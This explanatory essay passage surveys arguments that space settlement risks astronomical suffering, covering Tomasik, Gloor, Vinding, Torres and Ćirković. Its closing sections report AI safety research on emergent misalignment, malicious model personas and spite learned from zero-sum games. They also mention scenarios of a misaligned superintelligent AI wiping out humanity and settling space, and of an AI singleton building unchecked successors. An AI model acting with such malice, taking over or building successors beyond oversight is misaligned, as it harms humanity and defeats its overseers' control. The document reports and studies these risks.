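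Anthony DiGiovanni's reply challenges the moral assumption that enough happiness can make up for any suffering. If it can, then for any world of very happy people there is a better one that contains a larger number of people in pure agony, plus an immense number whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. DiGiovanni notes that weak suffering-focused views also imply it, because if suffering counts X times as much, X times as many barely good lives will still outweigh the agony. He takes this as a reason to prefer views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering.

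He also questions the forecast. Many people think a really good future needs many things, such as freedom, knowledge and love as well as pleasure, but suffering can be terrible on its own. A future that fell somewhat short of the ideal could therefore lose most of its value and keep all of its suffering, which should worry even people who aren't suffering-focused.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is a serious problem for simply adding up happiness and suffering, but supporters of settlement hope for superb lives rather than barely tolerable ones. They could reject that conclusion and still think superb lives are worth some suffering. DiGiovanni's point about the forecast is harder for them to avoid because it applies to the future they hope for. He concludes only that preventing extinction is not robustly good, and he opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely.

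### Whether the premise condemns life on Earth

Earth already has plenty of extreme suffering. If happiness can't make up for it in space, it seems happiness can't make up for it here either. R. N. Smart raised the most famous form of this objection in 1958, arguing that a negative utilitarian should want to destroy the world, painlessly or even violently, to prevent all later suffering. Ord adds that such a person would have to regard a mother's death as wonderful for her, and the best healthcare system as the one that saved the fewest lives.

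Strong negative utilitarianism is fully open to the charge, at least as a claim about which outcome is best. Lexical threshold views are open to it if even one future life will fall below the threshold. Mogensen notes that a defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, but this would also weaken the case against settlement. Requiring ten billion tortured lives instead of one does little to avoid the charge, since one estimate puts the expected number of future people at 10^28.

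Someone with a weak view can approve of life on Earth if their exchange rate is moderate, but they then have trouble rejecting settlement, because a thousand planets with Earth's mix of happiness and suffering would be a thousand times as good as Earth. To approve of Earth and still reject settlement, they must expect the mix to be worse in space, or hold that additional happy lives matter less and less while additional miserable lives always count in full. DiGiovanni points out that someone who holds the latter view could favor creating happy lives on Earth and still prioritize avoiding vast numbers of miserable ones in space.

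Non-utilitarians can reply more easily, because they can forbid killing people whatever the effect on total welfare. Declining to settle space kills nobody. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding holds that death is bad because of the suffering and thwarted wishes it involves, and that someone who never exists has neither. He also considers our world much worse than Omelas, and cites a survey in which about 200 million people placed their lives in the lowest category.

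Knutsson (2016), in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, argues that the objection applies equally to traditional utilitarianism. A utilitarian who wanted the greatest total happiness would have to approve of killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. This suggests that much of what seems monstrous in Smart's example comes from judging actions only by total happiness or suffering, which both theories do. Knutsson's argument doesn't remove the worry that a strong negative utilitarian sees nothing to regret in an empty Earth.

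### Imposing the risk on others

A different argument avoids adding up happiness and suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts from ordinary judgments about when people may expose others to danger. Driving a little less carefully than usual seems acceptable to get an injured passenger to a hospital, but not just to increase a passenger's pleasure, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same. Knutsson calls the passenger's extra pleasure a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad.

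He thinks a risk is especially hard to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the people exposed to it haven't consented, and someone else gets a pure benefit. Settling space on a large scale to create happy lives has all of these features. Future beings can't consent, and a happy future would almost certainly contain different individuals from a terrible one, because the two histories would differ so much. The victims of a terrible future would therefore have carried the risk for people who never came to exist.

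In Knutsson's comparison of cosmic futures, the people who might benefit are different from those who might suffer. Having children also exposes people to a risk of serious harm without their consent, and few think this makes it wrong, but the child who faces the risk is also the one who stands to enjoy the life.

The argument is strongest against settling space to fill it with happy beings. It is weaker against settlement as a backup for humanity, because saving people from a catastrophe is not a pure benefit. Knutsson would still limit extinction prevention to efforts that don't raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. A small refuge on the Moon might meet that condition, but a fleet of self-replicating probes would be much less likely to.

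## Whether waiting would help, and what these writers recommend

According to the third premise, waiting for later generations to decide whether to settle space doesn't reliably remove the danger. Someone could accept the first two premises, and so agree that settling now would be a bad bet, but still expect the bet to improve as people learn more about minds, morality and other planets. The third premise addresses that objection.

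### What later people would do with the choice

The reply appeals to option value, the value of keeping a choice open for future people who may know more. As Tomasik summarizes it, people can stop if they learn that spreading into space is bad, or go ahead if they learn that it would let them reduce suffering in some unforeseen way. The long reflection would be the most ambitious use of this option.

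Tomasik answers that waiting helps only if later people choose well, and he expects that they often won't. He also rejects the hope that a sufficiently intelligent civilization would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists, and he sees no reason why a superintelligence that found it would have to care. Many brilliant people, for example, know how farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

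In an essay on priorities for people whose main concern is preventing bad outcomes, Gloor argues that the option to decide later is most useful where it is least needed. If thoughtful altruists who are willing to change their minds end up in control, they will avoid most disasters. He worries more about futures that pass a point of no return before such people get to decide. He still gives the option some weight, because later people may discover something that changes which risks matter most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who defend preventing extinction, also concede that the option's value is small.

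Tomasik and Gloor are mainly answering people who want humanity to survive so that someone can make the choice. Their reply is a weaker objection to delaying settlement, which is a different policy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a century of thought would lead people to cancel a harmful settlement or make it harmless, and that the delay changes nothing else. Waiting then removes 30% of the expected harm. This protection is unreliable, as stated in the third premise, but better than none. Waiting would backfire if crueler people came to power in the meantime, or if it left victims elsewhere without help that settlers would have given.

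Tomasik concedes some of this. He thinks waiting and learning more is plausibly "Kaldor-Hicks efficient", meaning that the winners would gain enough that they could compensate the losers. He suggests actually compensating suffering-focused people with further concessions.

Tomasik also grants that a reflective civilization could reduce suffering. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. People might then experience extreme suffering briefly, under controlled conditions, before judging how bad it is compared with other things. They could also correct for faulty memories of pain. He warns that people might still disagree even then, and he doesn't expect whoever holds power to allow such a process.

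### Securing concern for suffering, and keeping it

Vinding is more specific about what waiting would have to achieve. He argues that astronomical suffering roughly requires both large-scale settlement and too little concern for suffering among those who carry it out. He finds neither far-fetched, since serious projects to colonize Mars already exist and people already run factory farms.

If both conditions have to hold, people could avoid the harm either by staying home or by making concern for suffering strong enough before they settle space. So timing can matter. A civilization that had abolished factory farming and protected artificial minds would probably settle space more safely than ours would. Gloor similarly contrasts uncontrolled settlement with a future in which compassionate, wise actors are in control, and he thinks the difference in suffering could be astronomical.

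So the third premise is plausible only if it means that such concern is hard to secure or keep. Tomasik cites a scenario of Bostrom's in which ruthlessly efficient agents outcompete beings who still value fun, leisure and relationships. Bostrom thinks only a "singleton", a single governing power, could prevent this. But Tomasik points out that a singleton might have inhumane goals, or lose humane ones as it modified itself. He also cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI singleton worried about alien rivals might build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals. Vinding thinks that even if people abolished suffering, they could never be certain it wouldn't return.

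Small risks add up over such long periods. If a civilization had a 99.9% chance of keeping its concern through each century, its chance of keeping it for 100,000 years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. This assumes the risk never falls. If people could make their institutions steadily more secure, the total risk might stay low, and waiting until they knew how would be well worth it.

### Distance and war

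One argument against settling space depends mainly on the distances between stars, which moral progress won't change. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, presents it in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) and in a longer journal article. Torres drew on work by the political scientist Daniel Deudney.

Torres expects people on different worlds to diverge, through natural selection and, more importantly, technology that alters their bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually one group might be unable to read another's intentions, or might doubt that the other's members were conscious and see nothing wrong with hurting them. Groups that distrust each other arm themselves, and each may mistake the other's defenses for preparations to attack, which can lead to a war that neither side wants. Scholars of international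 relations call this the security dilemma.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape such fear by submitting to a state strong enough to keep the peace. Torres doubts that any authority could do this between stars. Gliese 581, a relatively close star, is 20.4 light-years away, so news of fighting there would take 20.4 years to reach Earth. A ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would then need about 82 years to get there, and help would arrive about a century after the fighting began.

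Torres thinks deterrence would fail as well. With billions of civilizations in space, a victim might not know who to retaliate against. Attackers might redirect asteroids or use weapons nobody can yet imagine, and defenses have often lagged behind weapons. A civilization that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first. Torres answers those who expect democracy or trade to keep the peace by saying that nobody can guarantee distant settlements will have either. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the journal article, including this reply, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Torres concludes that for settling space, "the longer the delay, the better".

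Deudney's book *Dark Skies* also treats colonization as a source of severe threats. He favors more limited space programs that address problems on Earth, and a review in Law & Liberty, *Should We Boldly Go?*, emphasizes that he isn't against all activity in space.

None of this requires a suffering-focused ethic. The Nautilus essay argues from the danger of human extinction, which most moral views count as a terrible loss. That danger alone gives little support to Tomasik and Vinding's case, because a war that killed everyone quickly would end suffering along with happiness. The journal article is closer to their concerns because it presents settlement as a suffering risk, with civilizations that "wallow in perpetual anxiety" whenever they aren't fighting. But it relies on a general rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which people can accept without giving suffering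 priority over happiness. Vinding points out that settlement could increase both the chance of extinction and the expected amount of suffering.

### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković wrote *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* as a reply to Torres. His first objection is that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward kin come from natural selection. He expects our descendants to lose these drives if they live as software and copy themselves easily, and he thinks anyone who expects war to have other causes must show why. Torres has a partial answer, because the security dilemma requires only uncertainty. Peaceful minds might still fall into it if they couldn't verify each other's intentions.

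Ćirković also thinks Torres lumps together very different kinds of settlement. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, which he compares to delays in ancient empires. In his view, only settlement of the whole galaxy, with delays of millennia, or of several galaxies, with delays of millions of years, would create at least some of the problems Torres describes. This is a good reason to treat a Mars colony differently from an interstellar fleet. The comparison with ancient empires is less reassuring, because those empires fought many wars.

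He dismisses some of the weapons in Torres's article as fantasy. By his calculation, scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if converted entirely into energy. He thinks even ordinary interstellar war would rarely make sense, because defenders would have far better supplies and intelligence and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to steal. Attackers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere, and a movement that wanted converts could send messages or software instead of an army. Danaher adds that settlements with no shared resources and little contact might have less reason to fight than people crowded together on Earth.

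These objections are convincing against wars of conquest, but less so against a frightened civilization that only wants to destroy its neighbor. And if distance means that defenders nearly always win, it also means that nobody can force a faraway settlement to stop torturing the minds it runs.

Ćirković doubts that space would fill with every conceivable kind of mind. A being that wanted to build spaceships, for example, would soon outcompete one that wanted only paperclips. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that our descendants will leave natural selection behind, and it offers little comfort, because the beings that expand most successfully needn't be compassionate.

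Ćirković argues that even if diversity causes war, it will increase on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. Torres's reasoning would then justify suppressing diversity there by force. Ćirković finds this repugnant and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Declining to settle other stars is far milder than forcing everyone on Earth to be alike, but a lasting ban would need some authority able to stop every group that could launch a ship.

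Ćirković's last objection is that if spacefaring factions inevitably fight and have terrible weapons, a hostile alien faction could destroy or enslave a humanity that had stayed on Earth. Torres avoids this problem by assuming that no other civilization can settle space. Ćirković thinks it would be strange to bet humanity's future on that assumption.

### Bargaining with settlement's supporters

In 2013 Tomasik wrote that he would press a button to prevent humanity's descendants from colonizing the galaxy if he had to decide immediately. This follows from his 70% estimate. Yet he advises people who share his values not to fight settlement. He thinks that whoever keeps developing the technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, that these people will tend to be those who most want to expand, and that stopping them would take extreme measures.

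He proposes a bargain instead. Suffering-focused people would let others spread into space, and in return the settlers would agree to safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations full of suffering. The bargain trades a tiny chance of complete victory for a better chance of preventing a substantial share of the suffering. It would also let suffering-focused people benefit if settlement turned out to reduce suffering, which he thinks is about 30% likely. The two sides could start now by canceling donations that work against each other and funding a project they both support.

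Tomasik compares the relationship between "suffering reducers" and supporters of space settlement to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the best strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik would retaliate temporarily if settlement's supporters ignored suffering altogether. He also worries that hostility would make suffering reducers a despised group, just as people sometimes smear critics of technology by associating them with the Unabomber. He resisted the case for cooperation at first, but Carl Shulman persuaded him.

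The main difficulty is making the bargain last. Today's supporters of settlement can't bind whoever runs a colony in a thousand years, and if concern for suffering tends to fade, promises that depend on it may fade too. Tomasik wants robust arrangements, but his concrete examples are short-term. Safeguards built into the first self-replicating probes would be worth more than a pledge from the people who launched them.

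Vinding also recommends cooperation. He imagines two basketball teams that each have half a gym, and who would both do better by taking turns with the whole floor than by fighting over it. Most people already want less suffering, so he advises looking for measures they would support, particularly measures to prevent futures that almost everyone would consider hellish. He puts humanity's values perhaps 30 degrees away from his own goal rather than 180, so a backlash could do more harm than persuasion would do good.

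He therefore urges strict non-aggression. Violence alienates potential allies, and firm rules protect people from biased calculations about when an exception is justified. He also warns that dogmatic opposition to settlement might greatly increase suffering, because discouraging compassionate people from settling space could leave it to less compassionate ones.

### Whether to prevent catastrophes on Earth

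Cooperation doesn't resolve whether suffering-focused people should work to prevent nuclear war and other catastrophes, since preventing them would make space settlement more likely. In a rough 2013 calculation, Tomasik gave bad settlement a value of −1 and a probability of 70%, and good settlement a value of +1 and a probability of 30%, for an expected value of −0.4.

He supposed that nuclear winter had a 0.004 chance of ending technological progress permanently. Nuclear destruction that civilization survived was 40 times as likely, giving 0.16. He guessed that avoiding such destruction would make a later settlement 5% less barbaric, and he put the chance of settlement at 0.2. The value of preventing nuclear war was then:

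(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0

Tomasik said he had chosen the numbers so that they would balance. He soon doubted the wider argument, and in a note dated March 19, 2013, he wrote that he had become more worried that efforts to prevent extinction were increasing expected suffering.

The calculation also seems to omit Tomasik's 0.2 chance of settlement from its first term, which treats settlement as certain once a permanent standstill has been avoided. Multiplying that term by 0.2 changes it to −0.00032 and the total to about +0.0013. Preventing nuclear war would then reduce expected harm, even if it made later settlement only slightly more than 1% less barbaric. But even the direction of this effect is uncertain. Tomasik considered the possibility that some disruption might make people more concerned about suffering.

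Gloor is less favorable to preventing extinction. He imagines that 10% of futures resemble present-day Earth indefinitely, while another 10% contain astronomical suffering. Making the second kind of future one percentage point less likely would prevent far more suffering than turning every Earth-like future into a paradise. He therefore ranks preventing s-risks above both creating utopia and preventing extinction. He thinks preventing extinction might even be harmful on suffering-focused views.

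The second judgment depends on how likely survivors are to rebuild and how much suffering their settlement of space would involve. Gloor thinks a nuclear or biological catastrophe would have roughly an 80–93% chance of merely delaying settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. On those figures, preventing one would reduce expected suffering only if settlement by the rebuilt civilization would involve at least about 8–25% more suffering than settlement by ours. He suspects that a rebuilt civilization would be worse, but he isn't confident.

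He still tells suffering-focused people not to increase extinction risk, and he accepts that preventing extinction can be part of a fair compromise with everyone who values survival. He makes an exception for AI, where preventing extinction may also prevent s-risks, because a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity and then settle space itself.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk's current work

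The Center on Long-Term Risk now focuses on AI. Its *2025 Plans* called for building expertise and working relationships with leading AI companies and safety institutes. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, its experimental researchers studied how language models acquire malicious "personas", or bundles of related traits. They contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it malicious more generally. They also led work on a training technique that can help prevent emergent misalignment, and investigated whether models learn to be spiteful from zero-sum games.

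The center also works on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AIs bargain that should leave every party at least as well off. For example, two AIs might agree in advance to replace any threatened harm with a harmless substitute if negotiations failed. In 2025 the staff began drafting policies for AI companies and planned to turn them into concrete requests in 2026. They were also studying when their own interventions might backfire. The center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists personas and safe Pareto improvements as its two research streams.

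The center still addresses space settlement in the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, where it says that if AIs do end up misaligned, it would rather they be indifferent to us than malicious, and "non-space-faring than space-faring".
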